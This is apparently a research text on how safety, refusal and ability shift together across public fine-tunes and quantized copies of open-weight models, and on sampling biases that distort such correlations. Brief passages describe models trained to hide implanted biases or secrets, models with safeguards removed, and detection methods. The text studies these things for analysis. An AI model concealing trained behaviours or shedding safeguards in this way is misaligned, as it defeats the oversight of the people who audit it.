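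Some originals are repacked far more than others. Other people made about 1,800 repacks of one producer's 192 originals, or more than nine per original, compared with an average of 2.4 overall. This producer made 5.5 per cent of the originals but accounts for about 17 per cent of originals and repacks combined. A correlation across all the repositories would therefore give this producer's habits about three times the weight they have among the originals.

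If copies score the same as their originals, a sample in which each distinct model has w listings carries about as much information as

(Σw)² / Σw²

distinct models with one listing each. Suppose a researcher finds 100 fine-tunes, of which 90 have one listing and ten have 20. The 290 listings are worth only 290² / 4,090, or about 21 models. The researcher would do much better to delete the copies and keep the 100 originals.

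### Does quantization move traits together?

Quantized copies do not score exactly the same as their originals, and how much they differ depends heavily on precision. In *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, Kaya (2026) compared three small chat models with their 8-bit and 4-bit copies. The 8-bit copies gave different text from the originals for most prompts, and between 3 and 10 per cent of replies changed from harmful to harmless or the reverse. These changes mostly cancelled out, so the overall rate of harmful replies moved by no more than 1.2 percentage points.

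Some 4-bit copies changed more systematically. The table gives the shifts in percentage points for the most common setting in Kaya's software. In the first test, the researcher supplied the opening words of a compliant reply and let the model continue.

| Model | Continues a harmful reply | Complies with jailbreaks | Refuses harmless requests worded like jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | +6.2 | −2.3 | −1.0 |
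| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.0 | −10.3 | +5.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | −1.6 | +3.8 | −8.6 |

Only the +6.2 and the −10.3 were significant in the planned tests. The last two columns suggest that these dispositions move together, but three models are too few to establish that. The copy that complied with fewer jailbreaks also refused more harmless requests written in the same style, while Qwen3-4B did the opposite. The 4-bit Llama refused plainly worded safe requests about as often as before, so it may have become more likely to refuse jailbreak-style prompts without becoming more cautious in general.

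Kaya also tested whether any disturbance of the same size would have the same effect. Random errors as large as the real rounding errors shifted the models' behaviour in both directions, and the shifts averaged close to zero. Scaling the real errors from −1 to 2 times their size changed behaviour almost linearly, which supports the linear account of small weight changes, at least for these two shifts. These results also mean another 4-bit format can affect the same model differently. Q4_K_M, a format for the program llama.cpp, did not significantly shift either Qwen2.5-3B or Llama-3.2-3B.

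*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) reports larger losses of refusal. It covers 51 combinations of model and precision from six models. In nine of them, refusal fell by 12 to 68 points while a standard measure of text quality fell by less than 2 points or rose. Seven of the nine used AWQ or GPTQ, two 4-bit methods that use sample text to choose the rounded values. In copies with five to eight bits, the refusal rate, as judged by another language model, never changed by more than 3 points.

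Kadadekar's and Kaya's results conflict on Llama-3.2-3B. Kadadekar found that quantizing the model with AWQ or GPTQ lowered its refusal rate by over 20 points. In Kaya's tests, the AWQ copy barely changed and the GPTQ copy complied with jailbreaks about 5 points less often. The two studies used different prompts, and their copies may also have had different rounding errors, since each copy has its own.

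Kadadekar also correlated quality with safety across the different precisions of each model. For all 36 pairs of measures, the correlation was positive in some models and negative in others. This is good evidence against a strong link that holds in every model, but it doesn't show that each model has a real link of its own. If quality and safety were unrelated, all six models would agree on the sign for any one pair only about 3 per cent of the time, so noise would usually produce mixed signs.

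Quantization does not shift toxicity and refusal together in any simple way, so a single "safety" score for a quantized model could hide changes in opposite directions. In *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), toxicity scores fell in all eight 4-bit copies of four Llama and Qwen models, in one case from 56.5 to 25.6, while the 8-bit copies stayed within 3.4 points of the originals. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) found that quantization generally made models less safe, especially on harmful requests in languages other than English, but typically improved their scores on an English test of stereotypes.

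Loss of general ability is also a poor guide to changes in safety. Kaya measured general ability by the probability each copy assigned to the original model's harmless replies. At 4 bits, Llama-3.2-3B lost the least by this measure but had the largest shift in compliance. The exception is severe damage, as in Kadadekar's tests, where AWQ and GPTQ copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B lost both quality and safety.

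### Preparing a sample

The safest procedure is to keep one entry for each distinct set of weights, preferably at full precision. Weight fingerprints can find most duplicates. In tests by Bin Adil and Aamir, a Q4_K_M copy of Mistral-7B scored 0.998 against its original and 0.003 against an unrelated model, on a scale where 1 means identical.

No single cut-off can separate copies from fine-tunes. One fine-tune of Llama-2-7B had changed so little that it scored 0.9998, higher than the Mistral copy, and the software wrongly labelled it a quantized copy. The file format and the relationship listed on the Hub should therefore count as evidence too. Bin Adil and Aamir's software also can't unpack AWQ and GPTQ files, so these need to be checked another way.

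If only a 4-bit version of a fine-tune is available, comparing it with a full-precision parent mixes the effects of training and rounding. Quantizing the parent in the same way removes the difference in format, but the two models' rounding errors can still differ. Kaya found a shift of 10 points, which is as large as many that fine-tuning causes.

The 8-bit copies are better used to estimate noise directly from the changes in their scores, because they differ so slightly from the original. If a share c of the replies changes category, equally often in each direction, the overall rate on n prompts varies by chance with a standard deviation of about √(c / n). With 562 prompts and 10 per cent of replies changing, as in two of Kaya's models, this is about 1.3 percentage points. A 2-point difference between a fine-tune and its parent on such a test may therefore be due to chance.

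Noise also makes correlations between trait shifts look weaker than they are. The standard correction is

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of first shift × reliability of second shift),

where reliability is 1 minus the noise variance divided by the observed variance. If the shifts across a set of fine-tunes have a standard deviation of 3 points and the noise has one of 1.3, the reliability is 1 − 1.69 / 9, or 0.81. With the same reliability for both traits, an observed correlation of 0.40 becomes 0.49. This assumes that the noise in the two tests is unrelated, which a researcher can check by running both tests on the same 8-bit copies.

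## What can be concluded when the training data are unknown?

When uploaders don't say what they trained their models on, a researcher can find out which traits tend to shift together but usually not why. Training aimed at one trait may have changed the other (spillover), or developers may tend to include training data aimed at both (bundled training data). Either can produce the same correlation, so testing more models doesn't help distinguish between them.

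Most uploaders don't name their datasets, and disclosure became much less common among popular models between 2022 and 2025. Researchers can now often work out the subject of a narrow fine-tune from the model itself. They can't yet reliably recover how much of each kind of material was in the training data, which they would need to know to tell the two explanations apart.

### One correlation, several explanations

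Let Δ be the list of a variant's trait shifts, and let t be the list of how much of each kind of training material its developer used. A simple account of fine-tuning is

Δ = Bt + e.

B is a table of effects, with a row for each trait and a column for each material. The diagonal entries are the intended effects, such as the effect of mathematics problems on mathematics. The other entries are spillover. The last term, e, covers everything else, including training settings and chance.

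If t and e are independent, the covariances of the shifts are

Cov(Δ) = B × Cov(t) × Bᵀ + Cov(e),

where Bᵀ is B with its rows and columns swapped. Bundling affects Cov(t) and spillover affects B, but a researcher who tests models from the Hub observes only Cov(Δ).

Suppose there are two traits and two materials, the amount of each material has a variance of 1, and e is zero. In the first case there is no spillover, so B has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Each trait's shift then equals the amount of its corresponding material. If the amounts correlate at 0.8 because developers tend to use the two materials together, the shifts also correlate at 0.8.

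In the second case the amounts are unrelated, but each material moves the other trait half as much as its own:

first shift = t₁ + 0.5 × t₂

second shift = 0.5 × t₁ + t₂.

Each shift has a variance of 1² + 0.5² = 1.25, and their covariance is 1 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 1. The correlation is 1 / 1.25, which is again 0.8.

The variances differ between the two cases, but we can't use this to tell the cases apart when nobody has recorded the amounts. If the amounts in the first case had a variance of 1.25 instead of 1, the two cases would have identical covariances. But a developer who added one unit of only the first material would still leave the second trait unchanged in the first case and raise it by half a unit in the second.

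A correlation of zero is no more conclusive. Suppose the amounts of the two materials correlate at 0.8, and each material raises its own trait and lowers the other by half as much. Bundling and spillover then cancel exactly, and the shifts don't correlate. A researcher might conclude that the first material has no effect on the second trait, when it lowers that trait considerably.

This equation simplifies real fine-tuning. The LLM DNA experiment with mathematics problems showed that effects don't grow in proportion to the amount of data. Developers who collect more data may also train more carefully, in which case t and e are related. Both complications add to the possible explanations.

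### A role-play dataset

Suppose someone fine-tunes a chat model on stories in which the assistant plays a character, and the new model has a more dramatic tone and refuses fewer requests. The stories may contain both lively dialogue and replies that comply with requests an ordinary assistant would refuse. If the model refuses less because of those replies, a developer could remove them and keep the tone.

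Training a model to play a character might weaken its refusals even if every story were harmless, because the parent model learned to refuse while speaking as an assistant. Testing hundreds of models trained on the same stories wouldn't show whether the role-play or the harmful content was responsible, since all of them were trained on both.

How finely the researcher divides the data also affects whether this counts as spillover or bundling. A researcher who treats the whole dataset as material meant to change tone will call the loss of refusals spillover, while one who separates the dialogue from the compliant replies may call it bundling. The finer division is more useful because a developer can see from it what to remove.

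Datasets that combine such materials exist. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) studied models without safeguards in *Consiglieres in the Shadow* and found people using them for erotic role-play, among other things. One of their examples is Nous-Capybara-7B-V1.9, whose developers used three datasets deliberately stripped of alignment content. That model's parent had no safeguards, but if someone used the same datasets to improve the conversation of a more cautious model, its style and refusals might well change together.

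### How often do uploaders name their data?

*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) found model cards for 498 of the 500 most downloaded models in January 2026, but the cards varied widely in quality.

Few model cards name a training dataset. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) cites an analysis of 159,000 models in which only 14 per cent disclosed their training datasets. It also cites another analysis, of 1.82 million models, in which 96 per cent had at least one critical metadata field missing or wrong.

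Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, found a higher rate, linking 39,942 of 152,246 models, or 26 per cent, to a dataset. Their sample consisted of models with at least one "like" in August 2025 and those models' ancestors, so it left out many models nobody had liked. They also counted a model as linked if any of its ancestors named a dataset. An ancestor's dataset does little to explain a trait shift, because the shift depends on what the developer added in the last round of training.

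For *Model Hubs and Beyond*, Kadasi, Kondam and colleagues (2025) had four annotators review the model cards of 500 popular sentiment classifiers. Nearly 68 per cent of the cards had no information about training data, and the training datasets were disclosed for only about 15 per cent of the models. These models label text as positive, negative or neutral, so the rates for chat models may differ.

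Even a completed dataset field can be uninformative. The most common entry that Laufer and colleagues found across the Hub was "imagefolder", a generic label for a folder of images.

The best evidence on how disclosure has changed comes from *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), whose annotators checked the documentation of heavily downloaded models of all kinds. For a derived model, they counted only the data its developer had added, which is the right rule for studying trait shifts. The table shows the percentage of downloads in the paper's sample of 2,875 models that went to models in each category.

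| Period | Training data disclosed and available | Training data not disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 2022 | 79.3 | 9.8 |
| 2023 | 58.5 | 23.4 |
| 2024 | 53.5 | 31.6 |
| 2025 (to August) | 39.8 | 43.1 |

This large decline doesn't prove that people who fine-tune models have become more secretive, because the kinds of models people download also changed. Text encoders such as BERT, which turn text into numbers for search or classification, fell from 77 to 33 per cent of downloads over the same period. The January 2026 study of model cards doesn't show whether the decline has continued, because it covered safety terms, usage policies and licences.

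### Models that share a dataset

Uploaders often name the same datasets. The 39,942 models that Jewitt and colleagues studied had only 10,193 datasets between them, or about one for every four models. Kadasi and colleagues found that about 72 per cent of the sentiment classifiers with disclosed data used one of three datasets. In February 2024, Hugging Face listed 620 models trained on one of the three, TweetEval.

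It is useful to group models by training dataset, much as one would group them by base model. If 200 fine-tunes use only ten datasets, the sample contains only about ten different mixtures of training material, so a cluster bootstrap should resample whole datasets.

Correlations among models trained on the same dataset do little to explain why traits move together. If every developer used the same amount of data on the same parent, t would be constant and any correlation would come from e. If some trained for longer, the result could be even more misleading. Suppose each pass through a dataset raises mathematics by 4 points and lowers refusal by 2. Across models trained for different numbers of passes, the two shifts will correlate at −1 whether the cause is spillover or bundling. As with merges of two models, the perfect correlation would come from only one underlying fact. The useful comparisons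 are between models trained on datasets with different contents.

### Using only models with published data

Separating the two explanations can be easy if the datasets' contents are known. Suppose two people fine-tune the same parent. One uses 10 units of mathematics problems and 2 units of chats in which the assistant never refuses, and refusal falls by 3 points. The other uses 10 units of mathematics problems and 8 units of such chats, and refusal falls by 9 points. The extra 6 units of chats lowered refusal by 6 points, or 1 point per unit. The chats therefore account for 2 of the 3 points lost by the first model, and the mathematics problems account for the other 1.

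With many models, regression can also separate the effects of two training materials, but less precisely when developers usually use them together. If the amounts correlate at 0.8, the variance of each estimated effect grows by a factor of 1 / (1 − 0.8²), or about 2.8, so the researcher needs nearly three times as many models for the same precision. If the two materials always occur in the same proportion, regression can't separate their effects, however many models there are.

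Partial disclosure is worse because it can give a precise wrong answer. In the first case above, there was no spillover and the amounts of the two materials correlated at 0.8. If model cards list only the first material, a regression will estimate that each unit of it raises the second trait by 0.8, and the whole effect of bundling will look like spillover.

Well-documented models are also not typical of the Hub. Sentiment classifiers with more complete model cards tended to have more downloads (correlation 0.62), and better-documented models performed slightly better. In Wu and colleagues' sample from the whole Hub, the median card had 451 words among the most downloaded 10% of models and 234 among the least downloaded 80%.

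*Safety Direction Adapter* used a language model to check whether each model card described the task, training method, dataset and safety, then selected models by hand from those that scored highly. The paper acknowledges that this favours well-documented models. Effects estimated from this sample may be right for those models but wrong for the rest of the Hub, especially if uploaders who document their work also choose their data more carefully.

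### The same dataset on different bases

Comparing different base models fine-tuned on the same dataset can test narrower explanations, such as whether developers' choice of data is why instruction following and mathematics seem more closely linked in Qwen variants than in Llama ones. If the difference remained when both were trained on the same data, the choice of data couldn't be the whole explanation.

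This comparison can't separate the effects of the different materials within the dataset, because every model was trained on all of them. It also needs several variants for each combination of base model and dataset. Public fine-tunes differ in their training settings, so a single Qwen variant and a single Llama variant could easily differ for reasons that have little to do with their base models.

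### Working out the data from the model

When the model card doesn't describe the training data, the model may still contain evidence of its training. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) ran 10,000 ordinary web texts through a model before and after fine-tuning. They recorded the activations in a middle layer for the first five tokens of each text and averaged the differences between the two versions of the model.

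They then interpreted the average difference by converting it into the words it most resembled and by adding it to the fine-tuned model's activations as the model generated text. The second method made the text more like the training data. For example, a model trained on false facts about baking began to write about cakes when asked for an unrelated joke.

The researchers gave these results to an agent based on GPT-5, which could also ask the two models five questions. It identified the general aim of the fine-tuning for 91 per cent of 33 test models. An agent that could only question the models managed 39 per cent, even with 50 questions. The method worked about as well when it compared the fine-tuned model with the original pretrained model instead of the immediate parent, which is useful when the parent is unknown.

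But researchers had trained all 33 models for narrow purposes, such as giving bad medical advice or hiding a secret word. Minder and colleagues think the traces come from overfitting, because each model's training examples all shared a theme. Mixing ordinary web text into the training data weakened the traces, and when the mix was half web text, the agents generally failed. Broad chat training left little or no trace. The method is therefore likely to work best on fine-tunes with a single subject, where bundling is least concerning.

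Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, had more success with mixed data. They compared the scores that the two models gave to every possible next token, recorded the 100 tokens whose scores rose most at each point in the text, and identified the tokens recorded most often. This method found more relevant words than the activation method at every mixture tested, including one with twice as much web text as fine-tuning data.

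They also tested a version of Llama 3.3 70B that other researchers had trained to have 52 odd biases and then trained again to hide them. One bias was to include chocolate in recipes where it didn't belong. The method found words related to at least a third of the 52 biases. The choice of comparison text mattered, since one bias about colour words appeared only with Spanish or multilingual text.

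The most relevant test for bundled data used a model trained on two subjects, cake baking and comments in computer code. Kocher and colleagues grouped tokens whose scores tended to rise in the same places. One group consisted of baking terms in English and Chinese, another was mostly about code, and a third was almost entirely fragments of capitalized words from the headings in the training documents. This is a promising way to detect several kinds of training data in one fine-tune, but it doesn't show how much of each the developer used.

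Even a model's developer may not know everything the model has learned. *Reading the Finetuning Prior* (2026) describes a method that uses output probabilities to recover implanted facts. The language model that wrote the training data had kept inventing the same fictional person, and the method recovered that person too. A dataset's name and description would not have revealed that the person was in the data.

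### Identifying a known dataset

*Embedding-Space Fingerprinting of LoRA Fine-Tunes* (Rane, 2026) tested whether a classifier could recognise the field of a dataset it had never seen. Rane trained 36 adapters for Qwen3.5-0.8B, two on each of 18 datasets about medicine, code, mathematics, languages other than English or creative writing. The classifier predicted the field from the model's weights, its activations or its replies to 200 neutral prompts, such as a request to describe a morning routine. Guessing would be right 20 per cent of the time.

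| Evidence | Field correct, unseen dataset (%) | 95% interval | Exact dataset correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 42 | 19 to 64 | 100 |
| Activations | 61 | 42 to 81 | 100 |
| Replies | 64 | 42 to 86 | 94 |

Recognising the exact dataset was much easier than recognising the field of an unfamiliar one. In the main test, both models for each dataset were trained on the same examples, but accuracy stayed at 98 per cent or higher when Rane added models trained on newly drawn examples. Someone could therefore train reference models on the most popular public datasets and look for matches on the Hub. This would work less well if the training settings varied. When Rane changed the size of the adapters, the classifier based on weights labelled all five largest adapters as medical, while the one based on replies gave the same answers as before.

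Inferring training data from replies has a different drawback for a study of traits. If a researcher decides that a model's data included role-play because its replies sound theatrical, it would be circular to conclude from that model that role-play data make models theatrical. The method Lin and colleagues used to find models without safeguards has a similar problem. Starting from 1,218 known cases, they labelled other models according to their relatives and datasets, and found 11,598 in total. All 84 that they checked at random lacked safeguards, but labels based on the assumption that related models behave alike can't be used to test that assumption.

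Using weights avoids most of this circularity. *Watch the Weights* (2025) compares weights to find what fine-tuning changed, without needing the training data. *Graph Metanetworks for Transformer Based Language Models* (2026) comes closest to estimating t itself, by predicting from a model's weights the mixture of texts it was trained on. Its predictions had 25 per cent less error than those of earlier methods, measured by KL divergence, which compares two sets of proportions. The models were small and trained for the purpose, so the result is a first step towards doing the same for public fine-tunes.

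Estimates of t would need to be quite accurate. Suppose again that there is no spillover and the amounts of two materials correlate at 0.8. The researcher knows the exact amount of the first, but the estimates of the second are half signal and half noise. In a regression, each unit of the first material will then appear to raise the second trait by 0.59, although the true effect is zero. The noisy estimates remove only about a quarter of the false effect that would appear if the researcher ignored the second material.

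### How strong would an unrecorded cause have to be?

Without recovering the missing training data, a researcher can work out how strongly they would have to influence two shifts to explain the correlation between them. If a single unrecorded cause produces the whole correlation, the product of its correlations with the two shifts must equal the correlation between them. For example, a cause that correlates at about 0.63 with each shift, and so accounts for 40 per cent of the variance in each, could explain a correlation of 0.4.

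This can rule out minor causes. If the learning rate (how far each training step moves the weights) accounts for 5 per cent of the variance in each shift, it can produce a correlation of at most 0.05 between them. But this can't rule out bundled training data, because the choice of data could easily account for most of the variance in both shifts.

A more useful limit comes from asking how closely developers' use of the two materials could be related. Suppose the amounts have equal variances and correlate at c, each material moves the other trait s times as much as its own, and e is zero. The correlation r between the shifts then satisfies

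(1 + r) / (1 − r) = ((1 + s) / (1 − s))² × (1 + c) / (1 − c).

For an observed correlation of 0.8, the left side is 9. Each assumption about bundling then implies a particular amount of spillover:

| Correlation between materials (c) | Implied spillover (s) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.27 |
| 0.8 | 0 |
| 0.9 | −0.18 |

If a researcher could show that the amounts correlate at no more than 0.5, spillover would be at least 0.27. Models with published data can provide an estimate of this correlation, c, even if there are too few of them to measure spillover directly. Applying that estimate to the rest of the Hub assumes that uploaders who don't name their data combine materials in much the same way. If the amounts in their data correlate more strongly, the true spillover could be smaller than 0.27, or even negative.

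## How does it matter which fine-tunes are published, kept and downloaded?

A fine-tune usually appears in a study only if its developer uploaded it, it stayed online, and a researcher chose it. Often, enough people must also have downloaded it. If meeting any of these conditions depends on the traits under study, selection bias can create a correlation among the remaining models that didn't exist among all the models people trained.

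The selection of models can bias correlations between traits in either direction. Keeping only models that are good overall makes unrelated traits seem to trade off against each other, while including many broken models makes abilities look more closely linked than they are. Selecting popular models probably creates less of a false trade-off than one might expect, because downloads seem to depend only weakly on performance. Broken models are a more serious concern, and the effect of leaving out models that developers never upload is largely unknown.

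### How selection creates a correlation

Suppose people make thousands of fine-tunes of one parent, and the shifts in mathematics and refusal are unrelated, each normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Users who want a model that is both good at mathematics and cautious might keep only the models with the highest sum of the two shifts. A model with a low mathematics shift is then kept only if its refusal shift is high enough, so the kept models show a trade-off between the two traits even though the shifts are unrelated across all the fine-tunes.

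To find the size of this effect, replace the shifts a and b with

s = (a + b) / √2 and d = (a − b) / √2.

Before selection, s and d are independent and each has a variance of 1. Choosing the highest sums shrinks the variance of s to some smaller number v but leaves the variance of d alone. Converting back, each shift has a variance of (v + 1) / 2 and their covariance is (v − 1) / 2, so

correlation = (v − 1) / (v + 1).

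If the two shifts really correlate at ρ, the same steps give

correlation = [(1 + ρ)v − (1 − ρ)] / [(1 + ρ)v + (1 − ρ)].

| Share of models kept | v | Correlation if the true one is 0 | Correlation if the true one is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 90% | 0.71 | −0.17 | 0.36 |
| Top 50% | 0.36 | −0.47 | 0.04 |
| Top 10% | 0.17 | −0.71 | −0.33 |
| Top 1% | 0.10 | −0.82 | −0.55 |

A real correlation of 0.5 between two traits almost disappears when only the top half of the models remain, and it becomes negative when only the top tenth do.

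Whether selection makes the correlation positive or negative depends on what people want. Those who prefer a capable model with few refusals will keep the models whose mathematics shift most exceeds their refusal shift. Among those models, unrelated traits will correlate at +0.47 or +0.71 instead of −0.47 or −0.71. Two hubs with different users could therefore support opposite conclusions about the same kind of training.

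### What developers upload

Developers rarely describe the versions they decided not to publish, so the effect of this selection is hard to measure. If each developer trained ten versions and uploaded the one with the highest sum of shifts in two unrelated traits, those shifts would correlate at −0.49 among the uploads.

Someone who wants a mathematics model may check only its mathematics. Selecting models by one trait weakens any real correlation between that trait and others, but doesn't create correlations between unrelated traits. If the true correlation between mathematics and another trait is 0.5 and developers upload only the half of their models that are best at mathematics, the correlation among uploaded models is 0.33.

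Some uploads probably involve little choice. Laufer and colleagues found automatically generated model cards, which suggests that many people let their training software publish their models.

Storage costs give prolific uploaders some reason to be selective. In *Storage limits*, Hugging Face asks users to make sure that large uploads are useful to the community, and mentions likes and downloads as evidence. Extra public storage costs $12 per terabyte a month on a paid plan, so a 15-gigabyte model costs about 18 cents a month. This is unlikely to deter someone with one fine-tune, but it could affect accounts with thousands of models.

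### What stays online

There seems to be no published deletion rate for the whole Hub. About 5 per cent of the parent models that Horwitz and colleagues identified had disappeared, and Ilić and Gignac lost about a tenth of their thinned leaderboard sample within three months. If that tenth had been the worst models overall, unrelated traits would correlate at −0.17 among the rest, but there would be no bias if the models had disappeared for reasons unrelated to their traits. Neither deletion rate shows which case is closer to the truth.

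One account can make a large difference to which models are available. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* lists an account with 936 repackaged models, 11 per cent of all the compressed copies in the data. The account's profile and models had gone from Hugging Face by the time the paper came out. The account had picked models with keywords related to removing safeguards, so its disappearance removed a particular kind of model.

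Copies can also remain available on other accounts, or on other sites such as Ollama, after the original is gone. A researcher may then find only a quantized version of a fine-tune because the full-precision weights are no longer available.

Hubs remove some models because of their content. Civitai, a hub best known for image models, deleted at least 50,000 models that imitated real people, and users re-uploaded some of them to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. These weren't language models, but if a hub removed its most toxic language models, the models left to study would cover a narrower range of toxicity, which usually weakens correlations with other traits.

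Leaderboards drop models too. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that Chatbot Arena, where users vote on pairs of replies, had silently retired 86.6 per cent of its open-weight models by April 2025.

### What people download

*Discovering Hidden Gems in Model Repositories* (Kahana, Horwitz and Hoshen, 2026) reports that 0.0015 per cent of models receive 95 per cent of all downloads, while more than 90 per cent of models are downloaded at most 15 times a month.

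The first figure is hard to reconcile with other data, since 0.0015 per cent of two million models is only about 30. *Economies of Open Intelligence* found that 2,875 heavily downloaded models accounted for just under half of all downloads between June 2020 and August 2025. It counts at most one download per user per day, so repeated automatic downloads may explain part of the difference. Both sources still show downloads concentrated in a small share of models, and about 1.03 million of the 1.88 million models in that study had fewer than 200 downloads in total.

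Downloads don't always mean use. Software tests for vLLM, a program that runs language models, automatically download an old model called OPT-125M that few people otherwise need. To reduce this problem, *Economies of Open Intelligence* also gives counts that include only downloads within a year of a model's creation.

Selecting models by popularity biases a correlation between traits only to the extent that popularity depends on those traits. Kadasi and colleagues tested the 500 most downloaded of 1,207 sentiment classifiers on tweets, product reviews and financial news. Models with more downloads did slightly better, with correlations between downloads and performance of 0.20 to 0.27 on easy examples. These correlations became slightly negative after the researchers fine-tuned all the models on the same data.

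The choice of tests may explain some of the weak relationship between downloads and performance. For example, a German classifier ranked 12th by downloads but 266th by performance on easy tweets, which were in English.

The earlier formula can show how much bias such a weak link would cause. If the quantity that decides survival correlates with s at k, the variance of s after selection is

1 − k²(1 − v)

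instead of v. With k = 0.27, keeping the top tenth gives unrelated traits a correlation of only −0.03, compared with −0.71 when the sum alone decides. The link may be stronger across all 1,207 classifiers, because testing only the 500 most downloaded ones narrows the range. But even k = 0.5 would give only −0.12.

Popularity can be predicted from how uploaders present their models. Wu and colleagues recorded 31 features of 66,909 models, covering documentation, files and technical details but not how the models behave. A classifier using these features ranked a randomly chosen popular model above a randomly chosen unpopular one 86 per cent of the time when popularity was measured by downloads, and 85 per cent when it was measured by likes.

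The length of the model card was the most important feature in both cases. Popular models also had more code examples and more links to papers and GitHub. Wu and colleagues don't claim that longer cards cause downloads. Well-known organisations may write better documentation, and people may download their models anyway.

Likes and downloads correlated at only 0.36, so selecting models by likes gives a different sample from selecting them by downloads. Wu and colleagues found that quantized models made up 14.7 per cent of the most liked group and 31.1 per cent of the least liked group, but the difference was negligible when they ranked models by downloads. All these models had at least two likes, so the results may not apply to the much larger number with fewer.

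### Are the popular models the best?

Kahana and colleagues wanted to know whether users had already found the best fine-tunes. They tested 2,026 models (1,208 full fine-tunes and 818 adapters) on science questions, common sense, general knowledge, Python programming and school mathematics. Each test had 500 questions.

They defined a "hidden gem" as a model outside the top 1 per cent by downloads that is in the top 1 per cent by performance and beats every model in the popular group. They found one for each of the five tests and for overall performance in all four families. The table gives percentages of correct answers, and its last column gives the expected score of a randomly chosen model.

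| Family (models tested) | Popular choice, mathematics | Best variant, mathematics | Popular choice, overall | Best variant, overall | Random variant, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B (479) | 83.5 | 89.0 | 71.6 | 73.2 | 58.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B (650) | 89.7 | 92.1 | 78.3 | 79.1 | 59.9 |
| Mistral-7B (280) | 40.6 | 80.7 | 55.6 | 69.6 | 43.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (617) | 83.2 | 96.0 | 71.3 | 74.7 | 60.1 |

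Poor documentation helps explain why users missed these models. Kahana and colleagues found no published test results for 19 of the 24 gems, and only two had results relevant to their strengths. One of those two was the Llama variant that scored 96.0 per cent in mathematics. It had few downloads even though it appears to be Nvidia's official mathematics fine-tune.

The top score among many models overstates that model's lead, because it usually reflects luck as well as ability. Suppose 100 models would all get 80 per cent right in the long run. On 500 questions, each score varies by chance with a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500), or 1.8 points. If the errors are independent, the best of the 100 will score about 84.5 per cent on average, and the apparent gain of 4.5 points would disappear on new questions.

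The models in this study all answered the same questions, which reduces the role of luck because an easy set of questions helps them all. Even so, a lead of 0.8 points for the best of 650 Qwen2.5-7B variants could easily be luck. The mathematics gains of 12.8 points for Llama and 40.1 for Mistral are far too large to be luck alone, although the true gains are probably slightly smaller.

Kahana and colleagues also developed a faster way to find good models. It tests every candidate on a few questions, immediately discards all but 100, and uses the remaining questions on the rest. With an average of 50 questions per candidate, the models it chose had average ranks between 1.6 and 3.6. This is useful to someone who needs one good model, but a researcher who used the surviving models to study covariation would have the same problem as in the worked example, where only models with high total scores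 remained.

### Broken models

Most of the variants were considerably worse than the official releases. A randomly chosen variant scored between 11 and 18 points below the best official version in its family. Kahana and colleagues describe the vast majority of uploads as low-quality or broken. They selected 1,600 full fine-tunes but could run only 1,208, partly because some repositories lacked weights and some older models no longer worked with current software.

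A model can score low without being damaged. The researchers cut off replies after 50 tokens on multiple-choice questions and after 512 on mathematics and programming. A model that reasons at length before answering could fail under these limits but still work well in normal use.

Real damage lowers many abilities at once. Suppose two abilities are unrelated among intact models, and each shift has a standard deviation of 3 points. In a share q of the models, careless training lowers both abilities by a further 20 points. Then

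covariance = q(1 − q) × 20²

and each variance is the same amount plus 9. If 5 per cent of the models are broken, the covariance is 19, the variances are 28 and the correlation is 0.68. With 20 per cent broken, it is 0.88. The correlation shows only that broken models are bad at everything.

When a test measures a disposition such as refusal, the result can depend on how the test scores nonsense. A broken model that produces gibberish neither refuses a harmful request nor complies with it, so any correlation it creates between safety and ability is not evidence about its disposition to refuse. If the researcher counts refusals, the model looks less safe than its parent and safety seems to rise with ability, but if the researcher counts harmful replies, the model looks safer and safety seems to fall as ability rises.

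Removing models with low average scores, as Jin and colleagues did, is risky because it also selects on the sum of the scores. It is safer to look for damage without using the trait scores, for example by checking whether a model loads correctly, finishes its replies and avoids endless repetition.

Researchers should then report the correlation with and without the broken models. If removing those models, 5 per cent of the sample, lowers the correlation from 0.7 to 0.1, the original correlation was mostly due to the damage in them.

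### Choosing a better sample

Researchers often choose popular models, as Hawkins and colleagues did when they sorted search results by downloads. This is reasonable for describing what people use, but the results may not apply to other models. For example, *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* (2024) examined the 4,023 most downloaded of 555,755 models and gave a 2 per cent margin of error. That calculation requires a random sample, and it can't show how much the most downloaded models differ from the rest.

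Requiring documentation has a similar effect. *What's documented in AI?* (2024) reports that 32,111 of the 74,970 models on the Hub in October 2022 had model cards, and that those models accounted for 90.5 per cent of downloads.

Calculating trait shifts only for models with a listed parent favours popular models and leaves out most of the obscure ones. In March 2026, *TensorDex* (2026) found that family information was missing for 54.3 per cent of the top fifth of models by downloads, but for more than 88 per cent of those below the 40th percentile. Recovering family trees from weights would reduce this bias as well as the errors from shared ancestry.

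Relying on scores in model cards instead of testing the models would also introduce error, since Kadasi and colleagues found that about 88 per cent of authors overstated their models' performance.

A better approach is to list all the fine-tunes in each family and choose some at random. Kahana and colleagues did this in part. For each family, they selected the 300 most popular full fine-tunes and 100 others at random, and did the same for adapters where there were enough.

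Weights can correct for such a design. Each model counts in proportion to 1 divided by its chance of inclusion. If a family had 2,300 fine-tunes, the popular 300 would each have a weight of 1. The other 2,000 would each have a 1 in 20 chance of selection, so the 100 chosen would have a weight of 20. The weighted covariance is

sum of w × (Δa − average Δa) × (Δb − average Δb), divided by the sum of w,

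where w is a model's weight and the averages are weighted too.

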